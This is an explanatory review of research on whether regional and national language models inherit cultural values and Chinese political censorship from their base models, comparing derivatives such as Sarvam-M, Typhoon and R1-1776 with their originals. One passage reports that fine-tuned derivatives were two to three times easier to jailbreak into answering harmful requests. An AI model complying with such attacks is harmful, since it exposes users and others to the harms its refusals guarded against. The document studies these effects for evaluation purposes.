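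The researchers asked their questions in English by default. They also tried telling the models to answer as an average Indian, translating the questions into Hindi while leaving the instructions in English, and translating everything into Hindi. Most of the models followed Hindi instructions badly, so the researchers kept the all-Hindi version only for one set of opinion questions, where they read each model's probabilities directly instead of having it write an answer.

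The first test of values uses ten questions from the World Values Survey, such as how important God is in the respondent's life. Political scientists use these questions to place countries on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. With the default English prompt, the United States was closer to India on this map than any Indian model was. This result is the basis for the paper's best-known claim, that an American respondent is a better proxy for Indian values than a model built for India. Under some other prompts, Sarvam-M was closer to India than the United States is, but its base model, Mistral 3.1, was closer still.

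The second test uses 94 questions from the Pew Global Attitudes Survey on which Indians and Americans give clearly different answers. Each model gets a similarity score between 0 and 1 for each country, depending on how closely its spread of answers matches the public's. The difference between the two scores is its tilt:

$$\text{tilt} = \text{Sim}(\text{model}, \text{India}) - \text{Sim}(\text{model}, \text{US})$$

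A negative tilt means the model is closer to American opinion. All five global models given this test leaned towards the US, and so did Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2 and Nanda. The other three Indian models were close to neutral, which Agarwal and colleagues count as a failure for a model meant to serve one country. They conclude that the Indian models are no better aligned with Indian values than the global ones.

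Their similarity scores tell a more complicated story when each Indian model is set beside its base:

| Base → Indian model | Similarity to Indian opinion | Similarity to US opinion | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 | −0.10 → −0.11 |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 | −0.04 → −0.01 |
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 | −0.04 → 0.00 |
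| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 | −0.11 → +0.02 |

The tilt toward American opinion shrank or disappeared in three of the four pairs. Similarity to Indian opinion rose in all four, but so did similarity to American opinion. A likely reason is that the Indian models' answers had become less certain, so these changes may not show that the models successfully adapted to Indian opinion.

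One of the Pew questions, on whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country, shows how this could happen. Leaving aside people who refused to answer, 37% of Indians called it very good and 21% very bad, while 4% of Americans called it very good and 64% very bad. A model that always answers "very bad" has a similarity of about 0.23 to India and 0.54 to the US. A model that picks one of the four answers at random has a similarity of about 0.85 to India and 0.63 to the US, so it would look strongly Indian even though it favors none of them.

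The same effect complicates the comparison with an American respondent. On these 94 questions, the average similarity between Indians and Americans is 0.48, and four of the six Indian models are more similar to Indian opinion than that. This is partly because the researchers picked questions that divide the two countries. So the claim about the American respondent holds for the ten questions used to make the map, under the default prompt, but not for the larger set.

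Asking in Hindi moved the Indian models towards Indian opinion by an average of only 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, where −1 and 1 are the largest possible tilts. Aryabhatta and Gajendra ended up leaning slightly towards India. GPT-4o produced the Hindi translations, so some of this movement may come from its choice of words.

### Customs, etiquette and writing

Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether the models know how people in India behave. One set of multiple-choice questions covers customs, for example which god Hindus worship in the form of a monkey. Another describes a scene, such as a guest starting to eat with her left hand, and asks whether this is acceptable in the country named. These are the percentages of correct answers in the default English version:

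| Base → Indian model | Indian customs | US customs | Indian etiquette | US etiquette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 81 → 79 | 92 → 87 | 61 → 35 | 56 → 60 |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 57 → 52 | 69 → 70 | 36 → 36 | 44 → 38 |
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 57 → 45 | 69 → 59 | 36 → 37 | 44 → 40 |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 50 → 53 | 82 → 74 | 48 → 38 | 63 → 47 |

Guessing would give 25% on customs and 33% on etiquette. Regional training rarely helped, and the largest change in the table is Sarvam-M's drop on Indian etiquette. In one example, a dinner guest in India passes the salt with only her left hand. Mistral 3.1 correctly labels this unacceptable, while Sarvam-M labels it acceptable.

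The tests are small, though. The Indian etiquette test has 29 questions, so Sarvam-M's large drop there amounts to seven or eight questions. Its two-point drop on Indian customs amounts to about one of 46 questions. The paper marks that drop as statistically significant, which is possible only if it counts the 120 repetitions of each question as separate evidence.

Airavata and Gajendra scored close to chance on etiquette questions about both India and the United States. This supports the suspicion that their neutral position on the Pew questions came from weak answers rather than a balance between Indian and American views.

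*Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) points out that a model's forced choices in a survey can differ from what it produces in open-ended writing, so the last part of Agarwal and colleagues' study is a useful check. They asked 115 Indians to write short pieces about their favourite festival, food and public figure, and an email asking their boss for a holiday. Some wrote unaided, while others received suggestions as they typed from GPT-4o, Sarvam-M, or Sarvam-M with an instruction that it was helping an Indian user.

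Sarvam-M's first suggestions for foods and public figures were non-Indian 92% of the time, including pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. It did better on festivals, usually suggesting Diwali where GPT-4o suggested Christmas. But when one participant chose India's Independence Day, it suggested celebrating with a barbecue. Telling it that the user was Indian made all of its first suggestions Indian, although the descriptions remained generic, with phrases like "spices that tell a story". Essays written with Sarvam-M's help had an average similarity of 0.575 to those of the unaided writers, compared with 0.559 for GPT-4o. Nobody wrote with Mistral 3.1, so the experiment doesn't show which of these tendencies Sarvam-M had before its Indian training.

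### Twenty-two versions of one base model

In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) surveyed the values of more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to build a dataset called Re³Culture. Participants filled in two standard value questionnaires. They also ranked the values that mattered in concrete situations, first as they thought their community would and then for themselves.

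The researchers used the same material to test large general models, five regional models and 22 versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B that they had trained. They trained each version on one dataset's examples about one of the four countries. Five datasets covered all four countries, and a sixth covered only China and Japan. Each version learned from only 222 to 2,060 examples, and the training adjusted a small set of added weights while leaving the base model's own weights unchanged.

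All three kinds of model came closer to local values when told to answer as a member of the culture, but they were still much further from the full group of participants than random samples of that group were. Part of this gap exists because each random sample is drawn from the group it is compared with.

The 22 versions would have been ideal for measuring what cultural training changes if the study had also tested the untuned Qwen3.5-27B. Without it, the study can't measure the change from the base model for any of the four countries. The closest model tested is a Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters, and a difference from that model could be due to its size. The study also didn't test the base models of two regional models, the Japanese Swallow, built on OpenAI's gpt-oss, and the Singaporean SEA-LION, built on Qwen.

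In Yao and colleagues' human data, the average gap between demographic groups within a country was 0.306 on one questionnaire, nearly as large as the gap of 0.354 between countries. A model's answers can therefore be far from a national average but close to those of many people in that country. The models playing a cultural role generally resembled adults under 45 more than older adults, and they were closer to what participants believed their community valued than to what participants valued themselves.

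The questionnaires also predicted people's own priorities poorly. When participants had to weigh two values in a concrete situation, their questionnaire answers correctly predicted which one they would put first about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model's survey score may be an equally poor predictor of the advice it will give, for example when someone's elderly parent needs care.

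### Llama 3 in Thai and Norwegian

Direct comparisons with a base model exist for two other regions. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models in six languages. Two of them, Typhoon from the Thai company SCBX and Nordic-Llama3 from AI Sweden, were built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The models answered questions from sources such as school and citizenship exams, gave advice on local customs and continued a passage from a well-known local novel. Native speakers rated the writing from 1 to 5.

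| | Llama 3 → Typhoon, in Thai | Llama 3 → Nordic-Llama3, in Norwegian |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions answered correctly | 47.1% → 45.8% | 62.4% → 61.4% |
| Fluency of the advice | 1.0 → 3.0 | 2.6 → 1.3 |
| Cultural fit of the advice | 3.5 → 3.0 | 2.9 → 1.8 |
| Cultural fit of the story | 3.5 → 3.0 | 2.5 → 1.5 |

Typhoon's Thai is far more fluent than that of Llama 3, which received the lowest possible fluency score, yet the raters thought Typhoon's advice fitted Thai culture slightly less well. Only 15 people did the rating for all six languages, so one rater's taste could account for a half-point difference. Nordic-Llama3 got worse at writing Norwegian overall, which may have lowered its other ratings too. The tests cover knowledge and manners, not views on issues such as divorce or military rule.

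Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3 were both easier than Llama 3 to trick into answering harmful requests. Chae and colleagues succeeded in 15.6% of attempts against Llama 3, and roughly two to three times as often against the two derivatives. Evidently, a base model's refusals can weaken in its derivatives while its knowledge of Norwegian society stays almost the same, so researchers have to check separately whether each kind of answer carries over.

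### An early before-and-after comparison

In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) asked mT5, a family of small fill-in-the-blank models, the same value questions before and after further training. They turned 237 items from the World Values Survey into sentences with a gap, such as "It is ___ to do interesting work", and had the models choose between "important" and "unimportant" in 13 languages. The further training used a few thousand sentences, either from Wikipedia, the Bible or the Quran in Farsi, Hindi, Korean or Russian, or from English-language news.

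The smallest model, with 300 million parameters, kept most of its original answers in every language. Training it on 2,000 sentences from Wikipedia or the news changed between 7% and 35% of its answers, depending on the languages involved, and training it on the religious texts changed between 9% and 43%.

The changed answers don't seem to reflect values learned from the new text. Only 14% of the changes were specific to one training language. When two training languages produced the same change, fewer than 5% of the most influential training sentences were translations of each other. Choenni and colleagues suspect that the meaning of the text was not the main cause. The study did not measure how often answers change when a question is only paraphrased, so it can't show how many were unstable to begin with.

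The changes also did not bring the model close to real people's opinions, since its answers correlated weakly with national surveys both before and after the training. Choenni and colleagues report that the match mostly improved, but they compare every test language with each of four countries, so answers in Tagalog count as improving when they move towards German opinion. Of the four languages spoken in those countries, only German moved towards opinion in its own country, by 0.11 and 0.18 on a correlation scale after training on the Bible or the Quran. The Urdu, Serbian and Vietnamese answers moved away from opinion in Pakistan, Serbia and Vietnam, by between 0.06 and 0.15.

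These models are tiny by current standards, and developers of national models use far more text than the study did. The study is useful mainly for its method, which counts how many of the original model's individual answers stay the same in the model built from it.

### Whether the Western answers were inherited

The Indian results don't show that Sarvam-M inherited its lean towards the US from Mistral 3.1, the model it was built from. That would require Sarvam-M to give the same answers as Mistral 3.1 to the same questions, and to give them because it was built from that model. Agarwal and colleagues' averages don't establish the first condition, since two models can be equally far from Indian opinion while disagreeing with each other.

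Even identical answers wouldn't show that a regional model inherited its values from its base model. On the question about military rule, Sarvam-M gives "very bad" a probability of 98%, while 17% of Indians chose that answer. Llama 3.1 gives it 99%, but Sarvam-M isn't built on Llama, so it can't have inherited the answer from it. Models from different companies learn from overlapping web text and go through similar post-training, so we can expect them to share many opinions. A derivative's agreement with its base should therefore be compared with its agreement with base models it wasn't built from. If it agrees with its own base on 80% of questions and with the others on 78%, the base explains very little of its answers.

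Some of these comparisons may also use the wrong version of the base model. Agarwal and colleagues compared each Indian model with the instruction-trained version of its base, although the developers often started from the pretrained-only version. They argue that instruction training adds no new facts, which is a reasonable defence for questions about customs but a weaker one for opinions. If Meta's post-training taught Llama 2 to reject military rule, an Indian model built from the pretrained-only version would not have started with that answer. Similarly, the refusals that Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3 seem to have lost may never have been in the versions they were built from.

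Western answers may also come from the local-language text itself. According to Chae and colleagues, *Having Beer after Prayer?* by Naous and colleagues (2024) found Western biases even in models trained exclusively on Arabic text, which have no English-trained base to inherit them from. A model can pick up a good deal about the West from Arabic web pages, which include translated news, subtitles and product descriptions, and articles about American films. The paper's title refers to the suggestion of an alcoholic drink after Islamic prayers. A wrong assumption about what someone will drink isn't quite the same as an American opinion, but it shows that training only in the local language doesn't guarantee local defaults.

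Post-training is another possible source. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English instruction data into Hindi or other Indian languages and added little text by Indian writers. Nanda, for example, could have learned an American annotator's idea of a good answer from a Hindi translation. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) cites research describing a "cultural data funnel", in which explicit cultural content becomes much scarcer in the later stages of training.

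Regional models can also learn from non-Western models. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes a British model built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. A Chinese model, Qwen 3 235B, used a database of social norms to write 1,410 of the training examples, which give advice about British customs and make up about 0.2% of the training text. Around a fifth of the training examples came from Nemotron itself, because Drayson wanted to stop the new model from forgetting what the base could do. This trains the new model to keep answering like its base, so it could easily keep the base's opinions along with its skills. The report compares Jupiter-N with Nemotron on instruction-following, mathematics, safety and Welsh, but not on values.

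However, *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) cites work in which training on local-language data made answers fit the local culture better. It also reports that DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, did worse on tests of American values because views specific to the US had been filtered out of its training data.

### Why a model trained from scratch is the needed control

To separate the effect of the base model from that of the local text, researchers could train a second model from random weights on the same text, give it the same post-training and ask it the same questions. The two models would differ only in that the second had no Western base.

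| | If the base is the source | If the local text or instruction data are the source |
|---|---|---|
| Western base trained further on local text | Western answers | Western answers |
| Model trained from scratch on the same text | Local answers, or none in particular | Western answers |

The two explanations make the same prediction in the first row, the only row for which Agarwal and colleagues' four pairs provide evidence. If a regional model's values come from its base, a government that wants to change them should choose a different base or train its own. If they come from translated instructions, a new base could give the same answers as the old one, and the money would be better spent paying Indian writers to produce instructions.

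In the Indian study, Krutrim-2 comes closest to this control. Its tilt on the Pew questions is −0.11, the same as Sarvam-M's. If it really was trained from scratch, a Western base can't be the only cause of an American tilt. But its training text differs from the text Sarvam-M's developers used, and may contain plenty of English. The Arabic-only models weren't built on an English-trained base, but no one trained a Western base on the same Arabic text for comparison, so it's unknown how much more Western that model's answers would have been.

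A proper control would be hard to build because there is far less text in Hindi than in English, and a model trained only on a small Hindi corpus might be too weak to give stable answers. Judging by the Pew questions, such a model could score well on Indian values by guessing. Before drawing any conclusion from its answers, researchers would have to check that the answers stay the same when the questions are reworded.

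A cheaper experiment is to keep the local training fixed and change the base. Someone could train Llama, Mistral and Qwen on the same Hindi text and instructions, then look only at questions on which the three original models disagree. If each derivative kept its own base's answers, those answers would have come from the base. If all three moved to the same new answer, the training text would be the better explanation. Yao and colleagues did the reverse, using several datasets on a single base, so most of the tools for this experiment already exist.

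As with mistakes shared between languages, unusual answers are the best evidence that a regional model inherited its values from its base model. Almost every model rejects military rule, so agreement on that is weak evidence. A Chinese model's answers about Taiwan are much more distinctive, and a derivative that repeated them would be easier to trace to its base.

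## Political answers in models retrained from Chinese ones

Few developers outside China would train a model to give Beijing's version of Taiwan's status or the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) describes the rules behind that version. Since August 2023, China has required public AI services to uphold "socialist core values" and avoid content that undermines national unity. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in one test set and no more than 5% of those in another.

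Anyone can download Alibaba's Qwen models and DeepSeek's models, and developers outside China often build on them. Ito and Takaguchi found 19 models built on them by six Japanese companies by the end of July 2025. Some of these count as "domestic base models" in projects run by Japan's economy ministry. We can tell what a Japanese derivative has kept only if we know how the Chinese originals answer and whether they answer alike in every language.

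### Language against country of origin

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, 100 times each. The questions covered protests, dissidents and other subjects that the Chinese government has censored. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

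Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between languages within a model was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu conclude that censored Chinese text in the training data can't be the whole explanation, since it should mainly affect answers in Chinese. The Chinese and American models also differed much less on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models weren't just more cautious about everything. The study is observational, so it doesn't prove that the regulations caused the refusals.

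The Taiwan benchmark in Ko (2026), *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, points the same way. It has only ten questions, such as "Is Taiwan a country?", which Ko put to 17 models in English and Chinese. An answer passes if it acknowledges Taiwan's self-government and avoids phrases associated with Beijing. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and the score measures agreement with one side of the dispute. Averaging Ko's results by origin gives these scores out of ten:

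| Models | Questions in Chinese | Questions in English |
|---|---|---|
| 11 American and French | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| 6 Chinese | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Origin makes a difference of five points or more, and language less than one.

Ko reports that 15 of the 17 models are biased by language, but only 12 had different results in English and Chinese on any question. The other five include DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max, which passed no questions in either language. DeepSeek Chat had the largest gap, passing five questions in Chinese and one in English. Ko calls this gap statistically significant (p = 0.046), but the test isn't reliable with only four differing answers, and an exact version gives p = 0.125.

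Ko suspects that Chinese developers tuned the English answers as propaganda for foreigners. Ko also raises a simpler possible explanation. The Chinese questions used the traditional characters standard in Taiwan, which may have steered the models towards Taiwanese sources.

Newer models can depend much more on language. For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, the Slovak think tank CEIAS (2026) asked four Chinese models about 40 topics in each of 37 countries and territories. It counted how often content about China displaced the answer. Asked how Australia views the international order, for instance, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 soon turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. These are the rates on the ten most sensitive topics:

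| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

CEIAS asked each question only once per language and used a Claude model to score the answers. Still, a jump from 8% to 62% is too large to be explained by a few odd answers. Even Qwen gave political answers to questions about Taiwan, which CEIAS analysed separately. When asked about Taiwanese cuisine, it began by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

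The disagreement with Pan and Xu may arise partly because the studies counted different things. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that when they did not comply, they were more likely to deflect and less likely to refuse in Chinese. A count of refusals would miss some of that shift, whereas CEIAS counted answers that change the subject. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how favourably 19 models describe 3,991 political figures, and found differences both between models from different regions and between the six official UN languages.

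Where a model runs can also change its answers. Reporters Without Borders, in *Controlling information in the age of AI*, found that the DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen chatbots gave almost identical answers in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. But a chatbot includes filters outside the model. When DeepSeek's chatbot listed China's Nobel laureates, the whole answer vanished as soon as it reached the first letters of Liu Xiaobo's name. A developer who downloads the weights doesn't get that filter. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek R1's answers on sensitive Chinese topics stood out from those of a group of mostly Western models, while answers from a copy hosted by Amazon did not. Comparing a derivative with its base therefore requires running both sets of weights under the same conditions.

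### Four Japanese derivatives

Ito and Takaguchi put 300 questions to 25 models and collected 7,500 answers. The questions concern overthrowing the government, damaging national security and splitting the country. They come from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University published to help developers meet the official requirements. Ito and Takaguchi searched the answers for phrases that express refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot answer", or reservation, such as "as an AI language model".

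| Models | Average rate of refusal or reservation | Individual rates |
|---|---|---|
| 17 Chinese | 40.7% | 0% to 67.0% |
| 4 Japanese derivatives of Qwen | 11.7% | 0%, 0%, 11.0%, 35.7% |
| 4 Llama models | 5.8% | 0%, 0.3%, 1.3%, 21.3% |

Only one of the four derivatives is close to their average for refusals and reservations. Two showed none, and the fourth came close to the Chinese models' average. All four had continued pretraining on Japanese text, so that alone can't explain why they differ.

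Some answers stated Beijing's position openly. One from the derivative at 11% called Taiwan an inseparable part of China and cited the Chinese constitution. One from the derivative at 35.7% called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive". Neither answer probably came from ordinary Japanese training text, so both are good evidence that something from Qwen survived the retraining.

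The rates are less informative. Neither of those two answers, at least in English translation, contains a phrase of refusal or reservation, so the keyword search could count both as ordinary replies. A model could repeat the official line 300 times and still have a rate of zero. However, Ito and Takaguchi also read answers from the two derivatives with zero rates and found much less of Qwen's political character in them, which is better evidence than the rates.

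A refusal can also be ordinary caution. One question is how to use emotional manipulation to distort history and attack the Communist Party's image. Llama 2 13B refused to answer, as it probably would have for any other party. Its overall refusal rate of 21.3% is nearly twice that of the third derivative. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) controls for such caution by comparing how readily a model helps with claims critical of China and with harmless political claims. Claude Opus 5 helped with 83% of the critical claims and 70% of the harmless ones, so its refusals don't come from a filter on China. A similar control would show how much of the Japanese models' caution is about China.

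Ito and Takaguchi don't name the four models, so readers can't work out from the paper how much each derivative changed. Among the bases that Japanese developers used, Qwen 14B had a rate of 64.7% and Qwen 2.5 32B a rate of 44.7%. The derivative with a rate of 35.7% kept about 55% of its base's rate if it came from Qwen 14B, or about 80% if it came from Qwen 2.5 32B. Several of the other possible bases weren't tested.

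The main limitation is that all the questions were in Chinese, while Japanese customers will mostly write in Japanese. The additional training text was in Japanese, so the models' Japanese answers may have changed more than their Chinese ones. But they may still follow the Chinese government's positions, since the attitudes that Waight and colleagues trained into Llama 2 with Chinese state media carried over to Japanese. Asking the derivatives and their base models the same 300 questions in Japanese would help to settle this.

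### An American version of DeepSeek R1

The American search company Perplexity tried to remove the political line from DeepSeek R1. In February 2025, it released the retrained model as R1-1776, named after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the company identified about 300 censored subjects and collected 40,000 user prompts in several languages for the retraining. The model's page, Perplexity's *R1 1776*, describes the model as providing "unbiased, accurate, and factual information". It also describes a multilingual test of more than 1,000 examples, in which people and language models judged whether answers were evasive or sanitised.

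The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, tested the free version of R1-1776 and found that its English answers on most contentious subjects were more nuanced, but its Chinese answers were largely unchanged. The Chinese answers still included claims that Taiwan had been part of China "since ancient times" and that the Chinese government had done an excellent job on human rights in Xinjiang. The group gives examples without counts, so the size of the difference between the languages is unknown.

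Like any change confined to one language, the split could reflect either separate opinions in each language or shared knowledge with a separate habit of answering in Chinese. The split is surprising because Perplexity's retraining wasn't confined to English. There may have been too few Chinese examples, or the official wording may have been so common in R1's earlier Chinese training data that it took more training to displace. An average over a multilingual test could hide such a failure if most of the test examples were in other languages.

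A later paper, *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), compared two copies of a smaller, 70-billion-parameter R1-1776, one at full precision and one with its weights compressed to 8 bits, which makes a model cheaper to run. The compressed copy refused ten groups of topics, while the full-precision copy refused none of them. The two also behaved very differently in both English and Chinese. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's production service ran the compressed copy, although the company had evaluated the full-precision one during development.

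Compression may therefore explain why users encountered censorship that Perplexity hadn't found. It doesn't readily explain the China Media Project's result, because the compressed copy refused in English as well. If rounding the weights was enough to bring the old behaviour back, that suggests the retraining had only weakly suppressed it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes that R1's censorship is neither a removable mask over a neutral model nor a fixed part of its nature, and R1-1776 fits that description well.

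### A Chinese teacher and an American student

Developers can also use a Chinese model without building on its weights, through *distillation*, which trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers. In July 2026, the San Francisco company CTGT tested whether this makes the student's political answers more like the teacher's. It used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

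CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, describes the test in a Hacker News post, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each with a prompt about China and a similar one about somewhere else. One pair matched the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign that ended in famine, with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four language models scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with human scores on a sample of 96. On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's scores for the two subjects differed by 45 points. Every model distilled from DeepSeek stayed within one point of the model it started from.

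CTGT's student was an American model that started without DeepSeek's censorship and didn't acquire it from training on finance data, which contained nothing politically sensitive about China. The experiment therefore didn't remove any censorship, although Albergotti (2026) reported it for Semafor under the title *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. Gorlla expected the result, because earlier research found that a teacher can pass on a trait through unrelated data mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights. CTGT plans to test a Chinese teacher with a Chinese student next.

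CTGT also has a commercial interest in the question. It sells distilled models to companies in finance and other regulated industries, and Gorlla told Semafor that such firms hesitate to use Chinese models partly because they fear inherited censorship. The company says the models it sells don't use Chinese ones, and it has published its prompts and code for others to check. Neither the post nor the article reports separate results for prompts in Chinese.

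A model trained on another model's output may pick up its political positions when that output covers more than finance. Ko cites *R1dacted* (2025) for the finding that R1's censorship persists across languages and passes to models distilled from it. The China Media Project saw something similar in Bespoke-Stratos-32B, which a Californian company trained on R1's output. In both English and Chinese, the model recommended keeping an open mind about Taiwan and then insisted that the island belongs to China. The China Media Project doesn't say which model the company started from, so the claim about Taiwan may have come from that base model instead of R1.

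In CTGT's experiment, the teacher model came from one country and the base model from another. The student inherited its political answers from the base, at least when the training material had nothing to do with politics.

### Before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared pretrained-only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with their chat versions. The models came from seven families, four Chinese, two American and one French. They wrote 79 short stories about disputes between two unnamed countries and filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries. In one story, one country's military aircraft enters the other's airspace, and the other country shoots it down. The model has to choose which country acted more justifiably.

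Bladon and Bent read the probabilities of the two choices directly. They swapped the order of the countries and their roles, and also asked which country acted *less* justifiably. A model that really favours China should change its choice when the question is reversed, and the main results use only the 31 stories that usually passed this check. The score for favouring China is the average of

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{China acted more justifiably})}{P(\text{the other country did})}$$

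so zero is neutral and a positive score favours China. These are the Chinese models' scores in English:

| Model | Pretrained-only | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen's chat score converts to odds of $e^{2.91}$, or about 18 to 1 in China's favour, while the pretrained-only version was close to even. (Bladon and Bent call this an 18-fold shift, but the model started slightly below zero, so the shift is about 21-fold.) The other three Chinese chat models ended near neutral or slightly against China. During post-training, six of the seven families moved in the direction one might expect from the developer's country, including all three Western families, which moved against China, but with only seven families this could be chance.

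Qwen's preference was weaker when it had to explain itself in a sentence or two before choosing, which is closer to ordinary use. Its score fell to +0.84, or odds of about 2.3 to 1, and its actual choices favoured China barely more often than the other country. An instruction to be neutral also reduced the preference but did not remove it.

Prompt language also affected the scores. Qwen's chat version favoured China most in English (+2.91), less in Chinese (+1.92) and least in French (+0.89). Five of the seven chat models, however, favoured China more in Chinese than in English. The pretrained-only versions shifted in the same direction, and the difference between them and the chat models was well within chance.

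Bladon and Bent's clearest example of a language effect is the French model, Mistral. Its chat version scored −1.46 for France in English and +0.45 in French, the only one of the three languages in which it favoured France. Bladon and Bent read this as French bringing out a French developer's bias. However, five of the other six chat models in their table also have positive scores for France in French, and Google's Gemma scores higher than Mistral, at +0.57. Mistral's English score is also unreliable, because the two permitted answers had a combined probability of only 9% and the model would usually have written something else.

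Qwen's neutral score before post-training doesn't prove that pretraining left it neutral. As Bladon and Bent acknowledge, the pretrained-only model may have absorbed attitudes that a multiple-choice question can't reveal. Waight and colleagues' models, for example, learned attitudes from state media before post-training and still showed them in their answers afterward. Alibaba's post-training could therefore have created Qwen's preference or partly brought out an existing one.

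The test also leaves out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, where Chinese models' answers are most distinctive. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) partly fills that gap by looking for the topics on which a model's pretrained-only and chat versions differ most. Qwen 2.5's two versions differed more on sensitive Chinese politics than on any other group of topics, while Llama 2's differed less on it than on harmless topics on average. This suggests that Qwen's special treatment of these subjects comes largely from its post-training, though Alibaba may not have intended every part of it.

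*R1dacted* offers a rougher comparison between DeepSeek's R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored only 13.4% of 10,030 prompts that tend to trigger censorship in R1. Choosing prompts for their effect on R1 exaggerates the gap, but two closely related models from one company can evidently differ a great deal in what they refuse.

### Which checkpoint a national developer starts from

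A Japanese company that builds on the chat checkpoint (saved version) of Qwen 2.5 gets a model that already follows instructions, but it also gets the effects of Alibaba's training on what to refuse and how to describe China. The company then has to find and change any unwanted refusals or descriptions in every language its customers might use. R1-1776 was retrained specifically to remove such answers, and its results suggest that some can easily remain.

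If the company starts from the pretrained-only checkpoint, it avoids most of what Alibaba added in post-training, but it has to train the model to follow instructions itself, which costs more. Having a Chinese chat model write the instructions would save money but could bring the political answers back, particularly if the instructions cover history or current affairs. The model would also keep anything it learned from state media in pretraining.

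This choice might explain why two of Ito and Takaguchi's derivatives had rates of zero and another had a rate of 35.7%. They list an instruction-trained base, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for one of the Japanese models, ABEJA's. For most of the others they give only a family and a size, which may not be enough to identify the checkpoint the developer used. If the two derivatives with zero rates came from pretrained-only checkpoints, their Japanese developers may have had little to remove.

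The same uncertainty affects Agarwal and colleagues' comparisons of Indian models with their base models. Liu, Yu and colleagues point out that every copy or fine-tuned version of a model inherits the restrictions in its weights, but not those in the provider's own service. A buyer who knows only that a national model is "based on Qwen" can't tell which restrictions it inherited. The developer could resolve much of this uncertainty by naming the exact checkpoint and publishing how both that checkpoint and the finished model answer the same political questions in Japanese, Chinese and English.
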